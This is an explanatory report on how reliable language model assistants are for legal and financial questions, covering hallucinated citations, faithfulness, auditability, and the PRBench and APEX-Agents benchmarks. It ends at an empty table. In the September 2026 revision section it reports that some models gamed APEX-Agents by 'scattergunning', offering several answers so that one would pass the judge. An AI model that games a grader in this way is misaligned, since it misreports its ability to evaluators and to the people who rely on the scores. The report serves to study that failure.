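# The reliability of language model assistants for legal and financial judgement

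## What legal and financial judgement requires, and how a language model produces an answer

Language model assistants are software that answers questions and drafts work in ordinary language. Lawyers use them for research and contract review, finance staff use them for accounts and forecasts, and members of the public ask them questions they might otherwise have taken to a professional. An assistant's reliability depends on whether its conclusions are right and whether a reader can find out why it reached them. Assistants can fail in both respects. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), who introduced *PRBench*, a set of 1,100 test questions written by legal and financial professionals, say these failures slow professional adoption.

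### A tenant's question

Suppose a tenant in England asks an assistant in November 2026 whether their landlord's notice to quit is valid. The notice arrived on 10 November and tells the tenant to leave by 8 December, four weeks later. The tenant pays rent monthly, and the tenancy began on the first of a month. A competent housing adviser would establish the facts, find the governing rule, apply it, state what remains uncertain and recommend what to do.

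The question leaves out most of the facts that determine the answer. The adviser needs to know whether the landlord is a private owner, a council or a housing association, whether the landlord lives in the same building, and whether the property is the tenant's main home. The adviser would also ask to see the letter, because people use "notice to quit" for different documents. An archived version of the government guide *Private renting for tenants* used the phrase for the two months' notice under section 21, the old "no-fault" eviction procedure.

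The next step is to find the rule, which changed on 1 May 2026. The government's *Renters’ Rights Act overview for tenants* explains that section 21 ended on that date and most private tenancies became assured periodic tenancies, which roll on with no end date. A landlord who wants the tenant out must now serve a "section 8 notice" that gives a legal ground, such as rent arrears or a plan to sell, and must go to court if the tenant stays. Under section 5 of the Housing Act 1988, a landlord's notice to quit has no effect on a periodic assured tenancy. It still works against some other occupiers, including tenants whose landlord lives in the building, according to the housing charity Shelter's *Tenancies and licences ended by landlord notice to quit*. The notice to these tenants must be in writing and contain two prescribed statements, one about court orders and one about where to get advice.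 It must run for at least four weeks, or one full period of the tenancy if longer, and end on the first or last day of a period.

Under these rules, the letter has no effect if the landlord lives elsewhere and the tenancy is assured, because it is the wrong document. If the landlord lives in the building, it is the right document but gives the wrong date, because a monthly tenancy needs a month's notice and the first permitted end date after that is 31 December. The letter fails either way, but the tenant has less protection if the landlord lives in the building. That landlord can send a corrected letter immediately, and Shelter does not list a ground for eviction among the requirements. A landlord who lives elsewhere and wants to sell must give four months' notice, and cannot use the sale as a ground in the first twelve months, according to Advicenow's *Private Renters’ rights and evictions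 from 1st May*, a guide for tenants.

The adviser would therefore tell the tenant that the letter is very probably invalid, for a reason that depends on where the landlord lives. Advicenow also says that a notice to quit from a private landlord will be the wrong form, but that the tenant should get legal advice to confirm this. The adviser would recommend that the tenant stay, keep paying rent, take the letter to a housing adviser and expect a proper notice to follow.

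### A saver's question

Financial advice works in much the same way, except that the planner uses figures and a method where the lawyer uses a rule. CFP Board's *Practice Standards Reference Guide*, written for certified financial planners in the United States, divides the work into seven steps. The planner learns the client's circumstances, helps to select goals, compares the client's current course with alternatives, develops a recommendation, presents it, carries it out and monitors the result. A planner who cannot get the necessary information must limit the service to what the available information allows, or end the engagement. The planner must also document the basis for each recommendation.

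Take a client aged 60 with $400,000 in savings who wants to spend $24,000 of it a year, in today's money. If savings S earn a yearly return r above inflation, and the client withdraws W at the end of each year, the money lasts for

n = −ln(1 − rS/W) / ln(1 + r)

years. With r at 3% the answer is 23.4 years, which takes the client to 83. With r at zero the formula reduces to S/W, or 16.7 years, and the money runs out at 76. The arithmetic is correct both times. The seven-year gap comes entirely from an assumption about returns, and earning 3% above inflation usually means holding investments that can fall in value. That raises the question of suitability, meaning whether the recommendation fits this particular client. Poor health, dependants or a low tolerance for loss could each change the advice without changing any figure in the formula.

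### How an assistant produces an answer

At the centre of an assistant is a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … xₙ to a question q is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it:

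p(x₁ … xₙ | q) = p(x₁ | q) × p(x₂ | q, x₁) × … × p(xₙ | q, x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

A language model generates the number of a statutory section the same way it generates a preposition, and no step in this process checks whether the resulting sentence is true.

Training sets the probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers first feed the network very large amounts of data, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its nodes when the network makes mistakes. In post-training, developers then often adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can receive more reward than an admission of ignorance.

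Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that test scoring also encourages models to guess. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance p of being right then earns p points on average, more than abstaining. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the average would be 2p − 1, and guessing would score better than abstaining only when the odds of being right were better than even. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a stronger result, a proof that no language model can be free of false output across all inputs. Because the proof covers every possible input, it doesn't give an error rate for ordinary questions about leases or pensions.

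Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the final answer. The model computes each new token from the text so far, including these steps, so they can change the answer and often improve it. *State over Tokens* (2025) warns against reading the steps as a record of how the model reached its answer, even though they look like one. The text may be a valid proof and still not correspond to the computation that the model performed.

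Legal research products usually add retrieval-augmented generation to a language model. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare it to an open-book exam. The system first searches a document collection, often by converting the question and the documents into lists of numbers and looking for close matches. It then gives the model the question and the matching passages, and the model generates an answer from both.

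In law, a source that closely matches the wording of a question may still be the wrong one. It may come from another jurisdiction or an earlier year, or apply only under a condition that the user does not meet. The June 2025 version of Shelter's *Notice to quit from a landlord* matches the tenant's question almost word for word but still gives section 21 as a route to eviction. Current official pages can also mislead if the system finds only one of them. The government guide *Assured periodic tenancies* gives the usual minimum notice as two months, while the overview of the Renters' Rights Act gives four, and the correct figure depends on the landlord's ground. Magesh and colleagues point out that a model may follow a more common rule from its training data even when its input contains the right passage.

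Tools work in a similar way. The model outputs a request for a web search or calculation in a set format, and the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the text. A calculator would prevent arithmetic errors in the saver's answer but would not change the choice of 3%. An agent repeats this cycle many times. For instance, it might open a folder of leases, check each one and fill in a schedule before a person sees any of the work. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each of twenty steps is right 99% of the time, independently, and nothing corrects a mistake, the whole job is right about 82% of the time. Agents can also catch and correct their own mistakes, so the success rate on real tasks may differ from this estimate.

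Leading models could already pass legal licensing exams when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February. As of December 2026, the strongest models routinely work as agents and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### Where each kind of failure enters

An assistant can cite a real legal source and still apply it wrongly. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, give the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case in the United States against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the time to appeal is 30 days. An assistant that answers yes can cite a real rule on appeal deadlines, but a neighbouring provision allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. They distinguish eight such failure modes, most of which belong to a particular step of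 professional judgement. The table matches them to those steps and gives financial equivalents and a likely cause for each.

| Step | What goes wrong | Example | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the facts | The answer accepts a false premise or fills a gap with an assumption | Treating the landlord as non-resident without asking | The user gave an incomplete account and the model continued from it |
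| Find the rule, or the figures and method | The source does not exist, is out of date, comes from another jurisdiction or lacks the authority claimed for it; the figure is for the wrong year | Advising on a new section 21 notice in November 2026 | Old training text, or a search that matched wording alone |
| Apply the rule, or calculate | A real rule meets facts outside its scope; a formula receives the wrong inputs | The 30-day appeal period; a monthly withdrawal in a yearly formula | The common rule outweighs the exception |
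| State the uncertainty | Confident advice rests on missing facts, unsettled law or a hidden assumption | "Your savings will last until you are 83" | Training and scoring that favour confident answers |
| Recommend | The advice ignores a deadline, a required form or the client's circumstances | Telling the tenant to throw the letter away | An error or gap from an earlier step |

### Hallucination, process transparency, faithfulness and auditability

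A hallucination is content that a model presents as fact but that is false or lacks support in its cited source. Suppose the assistant correctly tells the tenant that a notice to quit has no effect on an assured tenancy, but cites section 5 of the Protection from Eviction Act 1977. The Act is real, but that section concerns the minimum length of such notices. The rule is in section 5 of the Housing Act 1988. This is a misgrounded citation, and Magesh and colleagues count it as a hallucination even though the conclusion is right.

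Process transparency is the extent to which an answer shows the formulas, sources, assumptions and steps that a second professional needs to review it. The sentence "your savings will last until you are 83" has almost none on its own. If the answer also includes the formula, the withdrawal and the 3% return, it becomes transparent, and a reviewer who thinks 3% is too optimistic can object.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that the reasons it gives are the ones that determined the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, since a fluent and persuasive explanation can leave out what influenced the output. For example, the tenant might add "this can't be legal, can it?" and the assistant might reply that the notice is invalid, citing the correct Act. If it would have called the same notice valid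 for a tenant who wrote "I suppose I have to go", the tenant's tone determined the answer and the explanation is unfaithful, even though every sentence in it is true. Some researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean agreement between an output and the user's input, a different property that *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls input faithfulness.

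Auditability is whether someone else can later reconstruct, reproduce and challenge how a result came about. The PRBench rubrics put it in the same category as process transparency, but a transparent answer may not be auditable, because auditability depends on records kept outside the answer. Suppose the saver complains two years later. The firm still has the advice, including the formula, but nobody can audit it because the firm kept no record of which model it used or which account data went in. For finance, *Auditable by Construction* (2026) requires that a reviewer can see the evidence for a conclusion and the reason for choosing that conclusion. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a log that reveals any later tampering. *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) grades auditability from 0, where a reviewer cannot reproduce the output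 at all, to 5, where a machine-readable trail allows a full replay.

An answer can be right but unexplained. "No, it isn't valid" would be correct for the tenant but would give an adviser nothing to check. A well-explained answer can also be wrong. An assistant might set out the rules for resident landlords, work through the calendar and conclude that the tenant must leave by 31 December, all with accurate citations, when those rules don't apply because the landlord lives in another town. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the result and the reasoning as separate things to evaluate.

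A private user may be content with a correct answer alone, but a solicitor or financial planner owes duties to a client and must be able to justify the advice, whatever software helped to produce it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, applied this principle when it authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, where named solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

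## How well models score on professional questions and whole tasks

Much of the evidence on how well assistants do professional work comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. PRBench, from the data company Scale AI, tests written answers to professional questions. Its best score in law rose from 50 out of 100 in November 2025 to about 61 in early December 2026. APEX-Agents, from Mercor, a marketplace for expert workers, tests whether agents can complete tasks using files and software. The best agent completed 26% of its corporate law tasks in January 2026 and 73% by the autumn, though Mercor changed the test in September. The two benchmarks measure different things, so their figures are not directly comparable.

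### How PRBench turns an answer into a score

Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals to write PRBench's tasks, 600 in finance and 500 in law. The lawyers had law degrees, and the finance contributors had a master's degree, the CFA investment qualification or at least six years' experience. Both groups based the tasks on questions they had asked chat assistants or that clients had asked them. About a quarter of the finance questions and nearly half of the legal ones are written from a non-expert's point of view. In roughly 30% of tasks, the question comes at the end of a longer conversation with a chat model.

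The expert who wrote a question also wrote its rubric, a list of 10 to 30 criteria, each a statement that is true or false of an answer. Each criterion has a weight from −10 to +10. A weight of +8 or more means that an answer fails without the element described, while +1 to +3 means an optional extra. Negative weights penalise errors and irrelevant material. The 1,100 rubrics contain 19,356 criteria, and independent experts agreed 93.9% of the time that the criteria were justified.

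A language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, marks each answer against one criterion at a time. Suppose an expert wrote a very short rubric for the tenant's question about the notice to quit, and an assistant's answer met three of its four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the notice is very probably invalid | +10 | Yes |
| Says that the reason depends on whether the landlord lives in the building | +10 | No |
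| Advises the tenant to keep paying rent | +7 | Yes |
| Says that the landlord can now serve a section 21 notice | −8 | Yes |

The score for an answer is

s = Σ wᵢIᵢ / P

where wᵢ is the weight of a criterion, Iᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and P is the sum of the positive weights. Here s = (10 + 7 − 8)/27 = 0.33. The assistant reached the right conclusion and still lost two thirds of the marks. A model's overall score is the mean over all questions, and a negative mean counts as zero.

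To compare categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a min-normalised score, which runs from the worst possible result to the best:

s′ = (Σ wᵢIᵢ − N) / (P − N)

N is the sum of the negative weights, −8 in this example, so s′ = 17/35 = 0.49. An empty answer would score 0 on the standard formula but 8/35, or 0.23, on the normalised one, because it avoids the error about section 21. An empty answer therefore gets a higher normalised score in a category with many negative criteria than in one with few.

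### PRBench results in 2025 and 2026

Akyürek and colleagues tested 20 models in 2025. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, scored 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. The top scores were 0.39 and 0.37 on the Hard subset, which is the half of the questions in each field with the lowest average scores across the tested models. Selecting questions this way guaranteed lower results. GPT-5 Pro's figures imply an average of 0.63 on the other half in both fields. The Hard scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure performance on questions that lawyers or accountants had independently called difficult.

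Scale AI reports that the models were good at following instructions but weak at handling uncertainty and at "supplemental insight", meaning relevant points beyond the direct answer. The scoring formula may explain part of the weakness in supplemental insight, since Akyürek and colleagues note that this category naturally has less negative weight than the accuracy categories. Differences between models within the same category are easier to interpret. For instance, on criteria about advanced corporate and international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16.

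Web search had a mixed effect. These are the Hard subset scores without and with search, each from a single run:

| Model | Finance, without → with | Law, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.336 → 0.347 | 0.352 → 0.398 |
| Grok 4 Fast Reasoning | 0.314 → 0.333 | 0.325 → 0.374 |
| GPT-5 | 0.394 → 0.382 | 0.377 → 0.383 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.323 → 0.290 | 0.294 → 0.281 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.266 → 0.207 | 0.297 → 0.255 |

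Akyürek and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to models relying too heavily on search results instead of giving a coherent answer. They also designed the questions to be answerable by reasoning alone, which limits what search could add. Search might help more with a question about a rule that changed last month.

By early December 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 led the Scale AI legal leaderboard with 61.2, followed by Muse Spark Open with 59.8 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 58.8. The leaderboard lists GPT-5 Pro at 49.9, which matches its 2025 result on all 500 legal questions, so the new scores should be compared with that result and not with the 37 on the Hard subset. In finance, Scale AI lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 59.5, Muse Wonder 1.0 at 58.7 and Muse Spark 1.1 at 55.0. The best finance score in 2025 was 51.

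Several newer models scored lower than GPT-5 Pro in law, including Claude Fable 5.2 at 49.0 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 43.1. Fable 5.2 ran at a lower reasoning setting than Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the ten-point gap between them. A lower setting can't explain GPT-6.2 Astra's result, because that model ran at a higher setting than the original GPT-5 and scored six points lower.

### What a missed point means

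Many criteria require a particular list of items, so answers can lose points for omissions as well as errors, and a score of 61 does not mean an error rate of 39%. One PRBench task concerns a bank's liquidity coverage ratio, its stock of easily sold assets divided by the cash it expects to lose in a 30-day crisis. The user asks how to keep the ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock without forced sales. One criterion, worth 10 points, requires the answer to state all four steps on a list. An answer with three of them gets no points for that criterion, though a bank treasurer might find it perfectly usable. Another 10 points depend on giving at least three numerical warning triggers, and 7 on naming at least two of six tactics for timing payments.

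Some omissions do matter. In the tenant's case, an answer that ignores the resident landlord omits the fact that determines how much protection the tenant has. The weights are supposed to reflect such differences, but the overall score combines serious omissions with trivial ones and with false statements. For example, it doesn't separately report the rate of invented sources, which studies of legal research tools measure directly.

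The evidence on opaque reasoning is narrower than the paper's conclusions suggest. Only the finance rubrics have a category for process transparency and auditability. The closest legal category, application of law to the facts, concerns whether the answer correctly states what the law requires in the user's situation, which an answer can do in one sentence. Akyürek and colleagues also say that models frequently reach correct conclusions through incomplete or opaque reasoning, but average scores for each category don't show how many answers combine a correct conclusion with a poor explanation.

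The marking is uncertain too. To check the LLM judge, the researchers had two experts mark GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers to 101 tasks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the chance agreement. Scale AI reports that the two experts agreed 79.6% of the time and had a kappa of 0.589, which implies a chance agreement of about 50%. The judge, o4-mini, had an average kappa of 0.603 with the experts, so it agrees with an expert about as well as another expert does. But the experts themselves disagreed on about one criterion in five. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over thousands of criteria, whereas a consistent bias, such as a preference for answers that echo the rubric's wording, would not. Scale AI still uses o4-mini as the judge, and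 the published check covers only answers from 2025 models.

Akyürek and colleagues claim in their introduction that these failures slow professional adoption, but their study scored answers and did not observe firms deciding whether to use a model. Scale AI's 2025 conclusion that models were "not ready for prime-time" in law and finance is also a judgement about scores. PRBench has no pass mark, so its scores alone cannot establish when a model would be ready.

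### Whole tasks in APEX-Agents

A professional who delegates work usually wants a finished result, and an answer that earns partial marks is of limited use if it lacks the figure the client needs. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with a much stricter standard. Teams of professionals acted out 33 projects in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, each over five to ten days. They produced emails, spreadsheets and documents, an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks, 160 for each profession, that an agent could complete from those files. They estimated that an average task would take a professional 1.8 hours.

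The agent receives one instruction and works alone, without web search. Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* describes a sample task in which the agent must work out the maximum liability of two companies under the US Oil Pollution Act after a shipping incident. It has to combine a claim summary, the relevant law and a survey of the ship, then write a memo. The rubric's three criteria are the exact figure for each company and the conclusion that their maximum liability is equal.

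Mercor's two main results are the mean score, which is the average share of criteria that an agent meets, and pass@1, which is the share of tasks in which a single attempt meets every criterion. An agent that calculates both liabilities correctly but omits the conclusion gets 67% towards its mean score and zero towards pass@1. Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX* reports that Grok 4.5 had a mean score of 52.2% in corporate law but a pass@1 of 25.4%.

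Vidgen and colleagues ran eight agents eight times on every task. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did best, with a pass@1 of 24.0% and a mean score of 39.5%. The top results were 25.9% in corporate law and 27.3% in investment banking. If an agent met each of four criteria independently 39.5% of the time, it would complete only about 2% of tasks. The actual figure is about ten times higher, so agents tend to meet or miss a task's criteria together. An agent that finds the right file and method often gets everything right, while one that starts from the wrong file may get nothing. Foody, Vidgen and Nitski (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents*, likewise attribute many failures to ambiguity, not finding the right file and losing track of information during the work.

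The APEX-Agents criteria are easier to mark than those of PRBench. Each task has about four, and most concern exact figures or specific conclusions. Vidgen and colleagues' LLM judge matched experts' labels on 98.5% of 747 criteria. Their published counts give a kappa of 0.96, compared with 0.60 for PRBench. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also the top-scoring model, but it wrongly passed only one of the 84 criteria sampled from its own outputs.

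These precise criteria reward only required content, so a false statement elsewhere in the memo loses no points. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a different legal test, gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every criterion. This rule applies in the version described on the page for Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*.

### The September 2026 revision

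Scores on the original test rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a best pass@1 of 30% in February, and Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 49.6% by June. In early July Mercor discovered that some models were gaining marks by giving several answers to a question that had only one, which *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls "scattergunning". A banker would normally have to choose between a valuation using the median and one using the mean, but the old judge checked only whether the correct answer appeared, so a model could give both and pass if either figure was right.

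Mercor withheld or removed the scores of models that did this. That may be why Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* later reported a new leader with a score of only 43.5%, lower than the best score in June.

In version 1.1, published on 8 September, Mercor cut the benchmark to 80 tasks per profession after three expert audits, and added information to the files so that every task has one correct answer. Mercor also repaired some of the software tools and told agents in the instructions not to hedge. A new judge gives zero on a criterion if the agent offers several answers in the hope that one is right. In a test set, this judge rejected 8.0% of the criteria it should have passed, compared with 5.3% for the simpler judge. If those errors were independent, flawless work on a task with four criteria would fail 28% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller, because the best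 agent now passes more tasks than that failure rate would allow.

In investment banking, Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 57.0% in June to 11.9% in September, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents*. Hedging is a likely reason, since Bennett and colleagues found that some older models lost more than 20% on pass@1 to the new rule. Most leading models moved the other way. Opus 5 went from 43.5% to 65.8% overall, as Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows. These changes happened without any change of model, so a comparison between January and autumn has to separate better agents from a different test. Claude Fable 5 has a published corporate law score on both versions, which allows a rough division:

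| Stage | Corporate law pass@1 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in January to best in June, original test | 25.9% → 40.9% | +15.0 points |
| Claude Fable 5, original test to version 1.1 | 40.9% → 67.8% | +26.9 points |
| Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra, version 1.1 | 67.8% → 73.4% | +5.6 points |

More than half of the rise from 26% to 73% therefore coincides with the revision, though that part isn't necessarily spurious. Vidgen and colleagues found minor faults in 10% of the 96 original tasks that independent experts tried, and Bennett and colleagues say that some tasks should have been more specific. The old scores probably understated how well agents handle clear instructions. Three audits ensured that the tasks behind the new scores each have a single right answer, which legal and financial work often lacks.

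The revised test also shows how often agents fail to look for missing information. Some tasks depend on a preference recorded in an email or a past document, and the instructions tell agents that such information exists. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the communications in 93.1% of its runs, but Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Kimi K3's pass rate on those tasks was 29.7% higher when it searched.

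Gemini 4 Argon has since taken the lead across all three professions with 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. Scores from other organisations may not be comparable, because they may use the older tasks or different settings. Artificial Analysis runs its own implementation, in which Qwen4 Max leads with 59.1% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 47.1%. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) used a June copy of the software and each model's default reasoning effort. It warns that its results are not directly comparable with Mercor's, which use the maximum effort.

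### Why the two scores moved so differently

The revision explains much of the difference, but the best corporate law result had already risen by 15 points in five months on the original test. PRBench's best legal score rose by 11 points in a year.

All-or-nothing marking can turn a modest improvement on each criterion into a large rise in completed tasks, but it doesn't explain these results well, because the mean scores rose just as much. The best mean score was 39.5% across the three professions in January and 88.9% in corporate law by autumn. For comparison, with four independent criteria and all-or-nothing marking, an agent that meets each criterion 70% of the time completes 24% of tasks, and one that meets each 90% of the time completes 66%.

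How the experts chose the tasks probably matters more. Experts writing APEX-Agents tasks could run leading agents of the time on their drafts and adjust the drafts in response. Brand and Burnham describe the tasks as "optimized to be hard for models" and say it is unclear how far this made them unrepresentative of real work. Scores on a test built around the weaknesses of late 2025 models start low and can rise quickly once developers fix those weaknesses. Scores on the full PRBench set started higher.

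The two benchmarks also test different abilities. In an APEX-Agents task, the agent can find or calculate the answer from the files and check its work along the way. In PRBench, the model has to anticipate which points an expert considered worth listing, and greater general ability helps less with that. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Both nevertheless score below GPT-5 Pro on PRBench's legal questions. It is very unlikely that they know less law. They may write shorter answers that cover fewer of the listed points, although longer answers did not always score higher in 2025, when some of the longest came from models well behind the leaders.

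Results on a third benchmark, APEX-1, give some support to this explanation. APEX-1 is also from Mercor and, like most of PRBench, uses written questions with a single reply. Muse Spark models took the top two places on APEX-1 in late September, with 75.6% and 74.0%, while no Muse model was in the top five on APEX-Agents. This evidence is weak because the top five models on APEX-1 scored within 2.5 points of each other, and the margins of error were about that large.

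The highest practical score on PRBench may also be below the top of its scale. If experts disagree about one marking decision in five, an excellent answer will lose some points that another marker would have given it. Nobody has published the score a careful lawyer would get, so it isn't clear whether 61 is mediocre or close to the practical maximum.

### Comparisons with people and with real work

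Human scores can change how a model's result should be interpreted. In *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, Barton (2026) hired 12 junior accountants to complete simplified tasks from Mercor's accounting benchmark, and they averaged about 37%. A model scoring 50% on that test would have beaten the average accountant, but its score would have looked poor without the human figure. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 was right in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. However, the tasks were well defined and of medium length, and the best agent scores 61.8% on the full accounting benchmark.

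The choice of tasks can produce the opposite impression. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November 2026 covering eleven fields, including finance and law, and the best model scored 12%. Because the makers of a test decide how hard it is, neither 12% nor 82% estimates how often an assistant will fail in a particular firm. To estimate that, a firm would need to test the assistant on a sample of its own work.

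These benchmarks also leave out some features of real work. Brand and Burnham point out that every APEX-Agents task starts from one fixed instruction, with no chance to ask the client a question or respond to feedback, and no wider company policy to consider. They expect higher scores to mean that professionals delegate more individual tasks and spend more time checking the results. In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capabilities index. The tasks were jobs that someone actually needed done, though they did not come from a law firm or a bank.

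## Invented, wrong and misdescribed legal sources

A legal citation is useful only if the source exists, supports the sentence that relies on it and applies to the user's situation. Overall benchmark scores don't isolate these failures, so researchers have also studied citations separately. Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that such studies should examine how each important claim relates to its authority, including the jurisdiction, date and court.

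### How a citation fails

The simplest failure is an invented source. American lawyers cite a case by the volume and page of the series that printed it, so "995 F.2d 348" means page 348 of volume 995 of the Federal Reporter, second series. A model can produce a reference in this format for a case that no court ever decided, or attach a real reference to the wrong name. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* at 995 F.2d 348, where the case on that page is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

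Other failures involve real sources. Magesh and colleagues found many of them in products that the legal publishers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. Some answers misstated a holding, the point of law that a court decided. Thomson Reuters' Westlaw tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the court held the opposite. The same tool reported that a federal appeals court had found a statute unconstitutional, when the court had rejected the defendant's argument that it was.

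An answer can also rely on overruled law. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI presented a California rule on vehicle searches as current and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, although *Lopez* overruled that rule. Other answers cite valid authority that concerns something else. Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case on tax court deadlines. Similarly, a Scottish decision on notices would be little help to the tenant in England.

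Some errors start with a false premise in the user's question. One question to Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI wrongly implied that Justice Ginsburg had opposed the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. The tool answered as if this were true and added more false details about the case.

### Tests of general chatbots and legal research tools

Early studies measured these errors in general chatbots. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl and colleagues asked language models about US federal court cases. They found hallucination rates between 58% for GPT-4 and 88% for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). Models were especially poor at stating what a case had decided. Liu and colleagues checked 300 such statements from the same dataset and could confirm only 42 as free of hallucination.

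Legal publishers offered retrieval-augmented generation as the solution to hallucinations. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that it reduced them "to nearly zero" in the Westlaw tool, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 questions that they wrote or collected. They registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, before running any, so they could not select ones that happened to produce errors. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts such as the author of an opinion.

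The researchers put the questions to the three commercial tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024, and marked every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if it was correct but had no citations. Another person independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original result on 85.4% of them.

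Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4, which had no documents to consult. Lexis+ AI gave accurate, properly supported answers to 65% of questions and the Westlaw tool to 42%. The 17% rate makes Ask Practical Law AI look safer than it was, because 62% of its answers were incomplete and nearly half of the rest contained a hallucination.

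The definition is strict because an answer with one false sentence counts the same as a wholly invented answer. This probably put the Westlaw tool at a disadvantage, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Both companies disputed the findings. The first version of the study did not include the Westlaw tool, and Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for a purpose it was not designed for. The Stanford team replied that the company had refused several requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). Thomson Reuters then provided access, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters later said that the Westlaw tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it, and that the study included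 types of questions the company rarely or never saw.

The objection about question types is partly valid. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and say their rates do not estimate how often lawyers encounter hallucinations in everyday use. But errors also occurred on ordinary questions, and Thomson Reuters did not publish the test questions behind its own figure.

LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its data suggested a much lower rate, and explained that a linked citation is one the user can open and review. Such a link guarantees very little. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case decided by another judge.

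The rates are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, which it dates to August 2025.

### What retrieval can and cannot prevent

Retrieval works best against invented sources, because software can check a reference against a database before showing it to the user. It also helps with simple facts, such as the year of a decision, that the model would otherwise have to recall from training. But it doesn't stop the model from inventing the content of a real source. The Westlaw tool invented a paragraph of a federal bankruptcy rule, apparently after retrieving a 1996 court case on the subject.

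References to invented cases now appear in legal databases too, because judges sometimes quote them in their opinions. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how the databases represent these references. A search tool that ignored a database's labels for them could pass an invented case to the model as real.

Magesh and colleagues compared the documents each tool retrieved with its answer, and identified likely causes of the hallucinations. Some hallucinations had more than one likely cause, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

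| Cause, as a share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
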